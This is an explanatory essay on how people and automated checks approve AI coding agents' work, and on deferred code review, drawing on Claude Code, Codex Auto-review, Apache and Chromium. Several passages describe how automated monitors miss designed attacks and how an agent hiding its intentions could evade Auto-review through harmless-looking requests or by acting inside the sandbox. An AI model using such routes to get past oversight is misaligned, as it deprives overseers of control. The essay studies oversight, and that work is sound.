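Anthropic bases part of its case for interrupting people less on how people respond to interruptions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. People may review more carefully when the agent asks before starting work, though the difference in rates doesn't prove it.

The comparison can't establish that, because approving a plan is different from approving a command. A plan shows how the agent has understood the task, and the user is the best judge of whether it has understood correctly. A permission prompt usually concerns a routine command for a task the user has already agreed to, and users may see dozens of prompts for each plan. To reject a plan in Claude Code, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change, so the 39% may include many requests for small improvements.

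Neither the plan nor the prompts are late approvals in the strict sense, because the agent waits in both cases. Users see the plan before any edits and the prompts during the work, so timing may well contribute to the gap, but nobody can tell how much. A better test would show the same plan to some users before the agent starts and to others after it has written the code.

The figures are still a reason to be cautious about approving plans on a timer. If Jules users would change close to 39% of its plans, the timer skips a review that often matters. A user who has left the page might have asked for a change.

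Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which command was wrong. The 1,053 testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The overlap between the testers' refusals and the automated blocks can be calculated from Anthropic's counts.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
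|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a tester and the automated check both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone, and it would have required interrupting the tester for approvals.

The testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue probably explains some of the decline. But each session had only one planted command, so the figures for different points in a session come from different testers. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the decline could be because quick clickers made up more of the testers still answering late in a session.

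Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, which uses the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they are doing.

All of these results are about harmful actions. The check screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Creating a table with room for only one delivery address is none of these, so it doesn't meet the check's criteria for blocking.

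### Automated checks and the finished pull request

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and has since extended this to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run. When the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

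Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although the agent still asks when the user's instructions depend on it doing so. This serves the same purpose as the timer in July. A user who comes back after three hours will find fewer unanswered questions, but the agent may also have made more guesses without mentioning them.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI has for Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the internet. Under manual approval, it has to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, it asks a separate agent instead. OpenAI separates the two agents because one whose job is to finish the task is under pressure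 to treat approval as an obstacle.

In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of these refusals and stops to ask the user after the other 3. Codex therefore interrupts the user 3 times instead of 720.

The reviewing agent approved 99% of requests, more than the 97% that Anthropic takes as a sign that people are approving by reflex. The two rates cover different kinds of request, but they show that a high approval rate is poor evidence of careless review, because most requests may deserve approval.

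Both automated checks make mistakes. Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled it, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Anthropic's check missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it.

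These checks can also delay a person's first look at the work. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents in auto mode work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. A team at Adobe uses auto mode to build and check web pages, and its engineers then review the finished pull requests.

In the shop example, an agent that had to ask before every edit would have shown the developer the tables before writing the checkout. The developer might have approved them without reading, but refusing would have taken hardly any work. If an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead, the developer can receive the tables and the pages that use them together. After eight hours of work at the earlier example's pace, refusing the design would mean a loss of 33 units, compared with 10 units of harm from keeping it. The automated check was only meant to stop dangerous commands, but it has in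 effect replaced a blocking approval of the design with a deferred one.

Users can avoid some of this by asking for a plan first. Claude Code's plan prompt lets them approve the plan and continue in auto mode, so they can settle the main choices and leave the individual commands to the check. This works only if the plan includes the choice that matters. A plan that lists only "tables for customers and orders" would not reveal the limit of one address. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

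Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode caused the increase, people have more finished work to review.

### Whether approving all day makes people worse reviewers

The figures from the paid testers fit the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge what an agent is doing, a person needs attention, knowledge of the subject and a clear idea of how far the task has got. People maintain these by doing the work themselves, and an agent leaves them less of it to do. Approval fatigue also makes them less attentive. As the agent improves, its user becomes less prepared for the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

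Mitchell and colleagues add that this could become a cycle. A company may treat approvals as a sign that its agent did well and use them to train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which users would then review even less carefully. The researchers have not measured this effect. Recording a timeout as the user's choice could make the problem worse, because the company would then be training on decisions that no user made.

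The paper reviews other people's research, some of it only distantly related to approving an agent's work. The closest study followed experienced developers, who tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence comes from people's own reports of losing concentration and from a study of brain activity during essay writing. There is good evidence here that people review less carefully in long sessions, but weaker evidence that they lose the ability to review.

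Anthropic and OpenAI agree that constant prompts lead to careless approvals, but they conclude that most of these requests should not go to a person at all. OpenAI argues that frustrated users remove the protection themselves, and it found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything an agent might do. An automated check that catches 89% of dangerous commands and doesn't get tired is clearly an improvement on users like these, or on testers who catch 14%.

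But the companies' results don't address the concern about knowledge. A developer who has seen none of the agent's steps may understand less about the shop when the pull request arrives, and the check can't show them what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but argue that no tool makes up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject. They say employers also need to provide breaks, change people's tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.

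They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. A developer who had first written down what the shop's customers need, including a second address for gifts, would be more likely to notice that the tables have nowhere to store that address. They also recommend planting known errors in an agent's work, much as Anthropic did with its testers, so that an employer can see when a reviewer has stopped noticing errors. Both ideas have drawbacks. People tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and an employer could use the results of planted errors to judge staff.

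*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and lists batch review as one option. Mitchell and colleagues favour batches over step-by-step approval, with the agent completing one logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together.

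How well this works depends on what goes into a batch. If the agent stops after designing the tables, the developer has one file to read and loses 1 unit by rejecting it. If the batch is the whole shop, the developer has much more to read, and the flaw is in the part everything else depends on.

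## One company's code review after AI doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, with no limit on their use of AI tools. The company reached the target in April 2026, when it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

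### How the comparison works

The researchers had 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when each developer used AI. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, rather than comparing users with non-users, because the early adopters were already far more productive. They then adjusted for the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If a developer's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' rose by 10%, the researchers would attribute a rise of about 18% to AI (1.30 divided by 1.10 is about 1.18).

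This comparison works only if the developer's output would otherwise have changed in the same way as the colleagues' did. Output was flat in the months before developers started using AI, which supports the assumption, but some may have also changed how they worked in the month they started. In the main estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, and one of those effects was not statistically reliable.

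The comparison applies to how much developers produced, while the company-wide figures on review are trends with no comparison group. The company also began to approve some pull requests automatically, so part of the decline in human review was its own choice.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

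The next table converts the percentages into counts, with 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start, because percentages alone can give the impression that people stopped reviewing carefully.

| Human review | Start, of 100 | End, of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. But of the 210 additional pull requests, only 26 received a written comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully, since a small, correct change may need no comment.

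Automated reviewers may not look for the same things as people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about improving the code or finding defects. Human reviewers also asked what the code was for and explained how things were done. Projects adopted 56.5% of the changes people suggested, compared with 16.6% of those AI suggested. Newer tools may do better, but a reviewer of the online shop's database design needs to ask whether customers send gifts to other addresses, which is more a question about the shop's business than about its code.

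### Evidence that quality held up

Developers usually undo a change with a *revert*, a pull request that reverses an earlier one. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, because each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. If careless review had let many more faults through, that share should have risen. The share of pull requests that people at the company accepted and merged also fell gradually, from 91% to 85%.

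He and colleagues also found that developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging one of their AI-written pull requests than after merging other work. But they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same amount. The developers seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

Pull requests written with AI also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They were as likely as the others to have a human review and went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers interpret the extra comments and time as reviewers engaging more with the code, although some of that time may have been spent waiting.

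Results from elsewhere are also reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely. If that also holds inside companies, reading every change as closely as before could take a lot of time and prevent few bugs.

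Longer review also gives an agent more time to build on the change under review. He et al. did not record how often the company's developers built on changes that were still waiting for approval.

### What revert rates miss

The company's revert rate is the share of all pull requests that undo an earlier change. It doesn't track whether each change was later reversed. AI-written pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this shows only that people wrote reverts without AI more often. It doesn't show how often AI-written changes needed reversing.

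Somebody also has to notice a fault before the team can revert the change that caused it. The shop's design works for every customer who uses one address, so the team may not hear about the problem until people start sending gifts to other addresses.

By then, reverting the design may no longer be practical. Suppose the team merged the tables on Monday, and by Thursday the checkout, order history and delivery pages all use them. Reverting Monday's change would break all three. The team would probably instead write a new change that adds room for more addresses and adjusts the pages, and record it as a bug fix or a feature. Revert rates are therefore likely to miss mistakes in designs that a lot of other code relies on. He and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from what a revert does.

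Bug fixes did grow faster than other work at the company. By April 2026, each developer was making about 2.6 times as many as before. AI may have been helping people clear old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones, and He and colleagues had no records that could distinguish the two. AI tools also write more consistent titles, which makes fixes easier to count. The check on repairs covered only fixes by the same author within two weeks. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

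### A stack of five pull requests

In a stack, each pull request builds on one that nobody has approved yet. Suppose the shop's agent opens five: the tables, the checkout, the order history, the delivery pages and the returns page. Each shows reviewers only what it adds to the one below. After all five are open, the developer reads the first and refuses it because customers can have only one address. The following then has to happen:

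1. The other four wait, because a stack merges from the bottom up.
2. The agent changes the tables to allow several addresses.
3. The agent *rebases* the other four, which means reapplying each one on top of the new version below it. It rewrites any code that assumed a single address.
4. The tests run again for each pull request, and people reread what has changed, including anything they had already approved.

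In the earlier example, refusing a piece of work costs 1 unit, plus 2 for each piece that depends on it. The following costs assume that every pull request in the stack depends on all those below it.

| Refused | Built on top of it | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 4 | 9 |
| Checkout | 3 | 7 |
| Order history | 2 | 5 |
| Delivery pages | 1 | 3 |
| Returns page | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the flawed tables does 10 units of harm, so the developer should still refuse them. With one more pull request on the stack, refusing them would do 11 units of harm, and the developer would do better to keep them. The real figure may be lower, since a returns page might not use delivery addresses.

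Stacks can also make review easier, because the developer sees the tables on a separate page and decides on them separately, instead of having to find a few lines among thousands. This helps most if the developer reads the tables before the agent builds on them.

Developers often upload the next change in a stack before a reviewer has had a chance to read the one it builds on. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) studied 29,580 stacks in 15 open-source repositories that use the code-review system Gerrit. The median gap between uploading one change and the next was 14 minutes. Most stacks were short, typically two changes.

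Stacked changes took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size. The difference was concentrated in very large changes, and one of the three groups of projects had almost no difference for most sizes. The study can't show that stacking caused the delay, because people may use stacks for harder work. But it does include cases like the shop's, such as one where a reviewer told an author that a change could not merge because the one beneath it had been abandoned, and asked the author to rebase it. Authors often rearrange stacks this way. About a third of stacked changes had a different change beneath them by the time they merged, most commonly because the author had detached them from one still in review. Rearranging a stack may save much of the dependent work, provided that work doesn't rely on the part the reviewer refused.

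A search found no studies linking the amount of dependent work to the chance of refusal. Belhouchette and colleagues had records of which changes people merged or abandoned, but they analysed time and effort. Even with such records, a fair test would be difficult, because authors probably build more on changes they expect others to accept. A low refusal rate for changes at the bottom of tall stacks could mean that reviewers felt unable to refuse them, or that authors had correctly judged which changes reviewers would accept.

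The nearest evidence comes from a study of 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people on GitHub. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable link between how long a pull request had waited and whether the reviewer approved it. This counts against the idea that delay alone leads to approval. The study didn't test whether reviewers are more likely to approve a pull request when other work depends on it, since a pull request can wait for days with nothing built on it.

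### Why studies of agents' pull requests disagree

It is unclear whether people are reviewing agents' work less carefully over time. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Over the same months, the approval rate for pull requests written by people in those repositories fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and if it had, approving more of it would be reasonable.

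*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same dataset, also found that approvals rose with experience. It predicted that reviewers' comments would show less effort too, but the language of the comments did not support this. The evidence that reviewers approve more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have stopped thinking about what they approve.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in open-source projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. At He and colleagues' company, the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%.

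These results can all be correct. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether anyone reviewed a change at all, whereas Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place. Open-source projects may have begun to review more of the agents' work while experienced reviewers wrote less about each change. The company was trying to double its output and had automated reviewers to take over reviewing.

The studies also differ on speed. Agarwal and colleagues found that open-source projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, while AI-written changes at the company spent longer in review. The company figures compare changes by the same author and adjust for the size of each change. A raw comparison may instead reflect that agents get more of the small, routine tasks.

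Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for people's was 21.5%. A developer who has watched the agent work may know the code well, but also chose the approach.

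Acceptance rates vary too much between agents for one figure to be useful. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, projects merged about 90% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 38% of those from Cognition's Devin. Some of this difference may reflect how people use the tools, since a developer who discards bad work before opening a pull request will have a larger share of the rest accepted. Merges without comment are also hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies that checked whether code quality explained them and found that it didn't.

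### How reviewers have adapted

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than they had before AI wrote much of the code, and 13% felt it less often. Almost half said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said of code authors in a rush, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

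Most respondents who reviewed with AI thought it made their reviews better and faster, but they didn't find it any easier than non-users to keep up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still help, because the people with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt them.

Some teams now also make design decisions later. More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code. AI can produce a working version so quickly that a team may review the design and the code together, in one pull request. The developer then approves the design after the agent has built on it, even if nothing merges without approval. This can be sensible when rewriting takes little effort, because a working checkout is easier to judge than a description of one. An engineering manager who works this way tells the team to care about the design document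 and not the code. People who follow that advice may find it easier to throw the code away.

Of the practices that respondents chose as most helpful, expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it came first, followed by telling reviewers what a change is meant to do. Another common rule was to request human review only when a pull request is ready, for example when its tests pass and the author plans no further changes.

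In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, some practitioners argued that requiring human approval slows everything down, while others thought it could speed work up if it applied only to risky changes. Belhouchette and colleagues recommend concentrating review on the first change in a stack. When that change needed a lot of review, the changes built on it tended to as well, although this could be because the whole project was difficult.

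Waiting until work is ready can conflict with reading the first change early. Waiting saves reviewers from faults that a test or an automated reviewer would have caught, but a person then sees the work later, when more may depend on it. The shop's developer could wait for a finished checkout but still ask to see the tables as soon as the agent has drafted them. The tables may lack tests and documentation, but the developer can already see that they have room for only one address.

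## Reviewing code after it has been committed

Software teams were approving work after the fact long before agents wrote code. In 1998, the volunteers who develop the Apache web server began letting trusted developers *commit* a change (add it to the project's shared code) before anyone else had read it. Other members read it afterwards and objected if they saw a problem. This is called *commit-then-review*, and the more common order is *review-then-commit*. Commit-then-review becomes deferred approval whenever somebody builds on a change that nobody has checked yet. All the evidence on how well commit-then-review works concerns code written by people.

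### The conditions at Apache

A slide titled *Commit-then-Review 1998* lists the problems the project wanted to solve. Its main developers had only scattered free time, reviews didn't happen when they were free to work, and some people contributed far more than others. A volunteer who finished a fix on Sunday might not have the votes to commit it until Wednesday, and then have no free time until the weekend.

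The solution was to rely on *lazy consensus*, defined as "silence gives assent" by the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees the web server and many other projects. In the foundation's example, a developer posts a fix and says they will commit it in three days if nobody objects. Under commit-then-review, the developer commits it without waiting. Silence counts as approval, as it does for plans in Google's Jules, but Apache's developers placed tight limits on this.

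The Apache HTTP Server Project's guidelines let developers commit only patches, which are specific edits to the code, before review. Ideas must be reviewed first, and developers have to discuss new features, large overhauls and anything doubtful before committing them. If a change alters what an existing function does for the programs that call it, at least three members must vote for it and none against before anyone commits it. The project asks for early votes on big plans "so as to uncover conflicts before too much work is done".

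Apache deferred review of repairs and modest improvements, but required approval first for changes that other work would depend on. The online shop's database design would not have qualified for late review under these rules, because the checkout and delivery pages rely on its tables much as other programs rely on Apache's functions.

Apache's members also chose who could commit. They usually invited people who had contributed for more than six months, and existing members had to agree. Once a change had been committed, any voting member could veto it by giving a technical reason, and nobody could overrule the veto. The author then had to reverse the change unless they could fix the problem immediately. Reversal was usually simple, because the guidelines discouraged half-finished work and asked developers to commit related changes together.

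A committed change did not reach the public until a release, which needs at least three votes in favour and more for than against. The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* describes such votes as the method for important decisions that are hard to reverse. For the project, that hard-to-reverse step was the release. Before then, a mistake mostly inconvenienced other developers.

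The guidelines still list as an open question whether reviewers should have a time limit for vetoing a change, perhaps two weeks. A limit would let people build on older changes without worrying that someone might remove them. But reviewers who found a serious fault in the third week would have lost their strongest way of removing it.

### How the two orders compared

Rigby, German and Storey (2008), in *Open source software peer review practices*, compared Apache's two styles of review using archived emails and the code's history, and judged the project's reviewing efficient and effective. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, repeated the analysis with a larger set of Apache's patches and added five other projects, three of which also reviewed code after committing it. The table gives the range of the projects' medians.

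| | Review before commit | Review after commit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 1.9 to 4.0 hours |
| Time to last reply | 23 to 46 hours | 5.6 to 19.4 hours |
| Reviewers taking part | 2 in five of six projects | 1 |
| Issues raised | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Lines changed | 11 to 32 | 12 to 35 |
| Author's time on the project | 275 to 564 days | 558 to 1,269 days |

At Apache, reviews after commit took 37% less time and raised about 26% fewer issues. Those figures are adjusted for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and the experience of the people involved. The projects kept no record of defects found in review, so the researchers counted an issue each time a reviewer inserted a comment in the code. The count therefore includes questions and false alarms.

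Reviewers may have raised fewer issues because they looked less closely or because they had less to find. Apache's developers were supposed to commit first only when they were confident in a change, and adjusting for experience doesn't account for that. The project itself warned, in a glossary quoted in InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007), that commit-then-review may let more bugs through because nobody has to review anything. Rigby and colleagues did not measure how many bugs reached users under each style, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

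Only 8% of Apache's roughly 32,000 commits between 1996 and 2005 drew a reply, compared with 74% of the patches that developers posted for review. Some of the commits had already been reviewed as patches. Rigby and colleagues treat a reply to a commit as a sign that someone had spotted a possible problem, because by custom developers wrote only when they had something to add. The other 92% must include changes that several experts read and found sound, but may also include changes that nobody opened. The archive doesn't show which changes were read, and silent approvals of pull requests present the same difficulty.

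Reviewing after commit doesn't seem to have turned into "commit-then-whatever", as one Apache developer had feared. Months with more commits also had more reviews (the correlation was 0.80), which suggests that reviewers kept up. But Apache averaged only about nine commits a day, and a few people did much of the reviewing. In a typical month, 16 people took part in reviews after commit, and the busiest joined about 13 of the 18 discussions.

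The speed of the replies is more encouraging. Across the four projects, people raised only 2% to 3% of issues more than a week after the commit, so most of the problems they noticed had little time to spread into other work. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since someone who found a fault months later might have reported it as a bug instead of replying to the original commit.

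### A simulation and a survey

Dependence between tasks can be a reason to commit code before reviewing it, because waiting for a review holds up the tasks that build on it. It can also be a reason to review first, because an unnoticed fault can spread into those tasks.

*Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation* (Baum, Kortum and colleagues, 2017) uses an event-by-event simulation of agile teams, which develop software in short cycles, to compare reviewing code before and after it is committed. The researchers varied the teams' circumstances and found that the better order depended on them, but in many situations the difference was too small to matter in practice.

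The model is a useful caution against assuming that review before or after commit is obviously better, but it is not strong evidence. In a 2016 comment listed in Software Engineering Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, Tobias B., apparently Baum, wrote that the team had no real measurements for a large share of the model's inputs. They had checked the model mainly by showing it to practitioners, two of whom went through it in detail. He added that with better data, they would probably have analysed the data instead of building a model.

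Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) were drawn to commit-then-review after watching experienced engineers wait hours or days for approval of one- or two-line fixes. For *Does code review speed matter for practitioners?*, they surveyed 75 practitioners, 39 from industry and 36 from open-source projects. In the industry group, 64% thought reviewing after commit would get code in faster, compared with 48% of the open-source group. Some 46% of industry developers thought it would make their jobs more satisfying, compared with 24% of open-source developers.

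The survey asked when engineers should be able to commit code with no review at all, which is more drastic than a late review, but it did not ask when a late review would be acceptable. Project needs were a good enough reason for 56% of the industry group and 41% of the open-source group, and the engineer's seniority was the other leading reason. Kudrjavets and Rastogi suggest that when an application won't build, for example, it may be sensible to commit a likely fix straight away. More than nine in ten respondents opposed abolishing review, and no open-source respondent was willing to give up security for speed.

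Kudrjavets and Rastogi recommend commit-then-review for teams in which most engineers are experienced, know the product well and can weigh the risks. They also warn that choosing who qualifies could divide a team, and that the people chosen might get used to skipping review even for large changes. The researchers recruited many of their respondents through social media and their own contacts, so the sample may over-represent people who share their views.

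### Why Chromium restricted later review

In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, developers could mark a change "TBR", for "to be reviewed", and commit it before the named reviewer had looked at it. An earlier version of the project's policy, Chromium's *Code Reviews*, allowed this for documentation, mechanical edits that somebody had already checked, and clean reversals of recent changes. Reversing a change that was more than a few days old, or that conflicted with newer code, required an ordinary review. Developers were not allowed to use the label just because a reviewer was slow.

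Developers used it more widely anyway. Abd-El-Malek (2013) told colleagues in *PSA*, a message to the project's mailing list, to stop using TBR for normal development. James Hawkins, one of the *owners* who approve changes to particular parts of the code, replied that most of the TBR changes he received were ones their authors considered trivial, and that trivial changes can cause catastrophic bugs. Another developer often found that he was the named reviewer of changes he had never received an email about. On the authors' side, Dominic Mazzoni described the frustration of waiting four or five days for an owner to review fewer than ten lines.

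By 2018, some developers were using the label with no later review in mind. When somebody renamed a widely used function, the policy called for naming an owner of every affected directory. Charette (2018), in *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes*, called it "absolutely pointless" to do this for 50 people who had no real say. He had been naming an owner who had already approved the change, which the software accepted. A colleague objected that the record would suggest the change still needed review when nobody intended to review it, but the project made Charette's method official within a week.

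Chromium ended these bypasses in March 2021. Its announcement, *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*, gives two reasons: to protect the integrity of the code and to stop people from using TBR to avoid owners' approval. The announcement has no figures on bugs in changes reviewed late, so it is weak evidence that late review let more bugs in, but it does show how a narrow exception can become a general way around a check.

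Some exceptions remain. A bot can approve clean reversals and other changes that meet strict tests of harmlessness, but it can't give an owner's approval. Even a clean reversal can be unsafe, and if a bot could give that approval, one person could reverse a security fix without involving anyone else.

Stricter review also caused problems. Clinton (2022), in *PSA*, announced that Chromium, to comply with Google policy, would cancel existing approvals if the author added or removed a file. Avi Drissman, who handles about 2,000 reviews a year, wrote that his queue had roughly doubled and that he often had little choice but to trust the author and approve again. Others avoided adding tests because a new test file would cancel their approvals. People who were happy with the rule had less reason to write in, but the complaints show that making work wait for approval can also lead reviewers to approve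 changes without thinking about them.

### Apache's conditions when the author is an agent

Open-source reviewers expect a change to be small, independent and complete. An agent can make small, complete changes, but they may not be independent. Review is still useful after fifty unrelated bug fixes have been in the shared code until the evening, because a reviewer can reverse one without affecting the others.

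The difficulty with unrelated fixes is finding people to read them. If a team's agents commit 90 changes a day, ten times Apache's average, and 8% of them deserve an objection, reviewers have to read all 90 to find about seven. Reviewers were already falling behind at the company that doubled its output with AI.

When an agent's changes build on each other, even reviews as fast as Apache's may often come too late. In the earlier example, refusing the flawed tables stops being worthwhile after two and a quarter hours. The median first reply took 1.9 to 4.0 hours across the four projects, by which time refusal would do 8.6 to 17 units of harm, compared with 10 for keeping the flaw. A quarter of first replies took longer than about 9 to 13 hours, depending on the project, and refusal after nine hours would do 37 units of harm.

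Trust is harder to carry over to agents. Apache's members knew a new committer from months of work. A team could keep a similar record for an agent, such as how often people reversed its database changes, but the record would become less useful whenever the company behind the agent replaced the model. The developer who runs the agent could act as the committer instead, since Apache already makes committers responsible for code they bring in from others. But if that developer reads every change before committing it, the team is using review-then-commit again.

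An agent does better than a volunteer at responding to a veto. Apache let a vetoed change stay if its author could fix it immediately, and an agent can start on a fix at any hour. This helps more with an isolated fault than with a fault in the shop's tables.

A team that votes on each release protects its users the way Apache does. If a team instead deploys every commit within minutes, customers may run into a fault before any reviewer finds it, and reverting the code won't recover a parcel that has already gone to the wrong address.

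Apache's division between ideas and patches is probably the easiest condition to keep. The shop's agent could wait for approval of the tables, then commit small page edits for someone to read later. Somebody still has to decide which changes can be committed before review, and Chromium's experience with "trivial" changes suggests it shouldn't be the author. An edit limiting each customer to one address might be only two lines long, but a rule that any change to the files defining the tables must wait for approval would cover it, however small the agent thought it was.

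## Changes to IT systems approved late or against a fixed date

Banks, tax offices and other organisations that depend on large computer systems usually follow a formal procedure called *change management*, in which somebody other than the author approves each change to a running system, normally before it happens. Approving a change in advance, rather than deferring approval, doesn't guarantee that it will work. The British bank TSB obtained every approval before it moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, and many of them then couldn't use their accounts.

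### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Organisations commonly sort changes into three kinds. A *standard change* is routine and low-risk, such as setting up a new employee's account, and staff can make it without asking because the method is already approved. A *normal change* needs its own approval. Its author describes the change, the tests and how to reverse it, and other people assess the risk. Many organisations send the riskier normal changes to a *change advisory board*, a group from outside the team that meets regularly, and some send all of them. An *emergency change* is a repair that can't wait for the next meeting.

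Organisations control IT changes because even necessary ones can break things. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Information Technology Change Management Controls* (2018) describes every change as a risk to the stability of complex systems, including changes that fix security holes. The IRS, the US tax agency, has rules for every stage of a change, from the request and risk assessment to authorisation, scheduling and a final check that it worked.

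Suppose the online shop's checkout stops taking payments on Saturday night. An engineer finds a faulty setting, phones the manager on duty, corrects the setting and fills in the change request on Monday. The board approves the change after it has been made. Hospitals make a similar exception when a patient needs a drug before a pharmacist can check the order.

Teams can misuse the emergency route for changes that were merely late. A team that missed the board's meeting has the same incentive to defer approval as the Chromium developers who marked ordinary changes "to be reviewed". Auditors can look for this misuse by comparing the date of each approval with the date of the change.

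The public can't always see what auditors find. DeKalb County's Office of Independent Internal Audit sampled 11 installations and 4 emergency changes for its *Application Change Management Audit*. It concluded that the county's approval process needed improvement, but most of the details are blacked out in the published report. The US State Department's inspector general had an accounting firm check whether the department's change board authorised and tested changes properly. One recommendation, which the inspector general has since closed, was to hold officials accountable for missing deadlines in the board's process.

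A team that can't get an answer by the deadline may go ahead without approval or call its change an emergency. A count of late approvals would show only how often teams made changes before they were approved. To judge whether the later review was a real check, an auditor would also have to count how many emergency changes the reviewers reversed or altered.

### DORA's findings on outside approval

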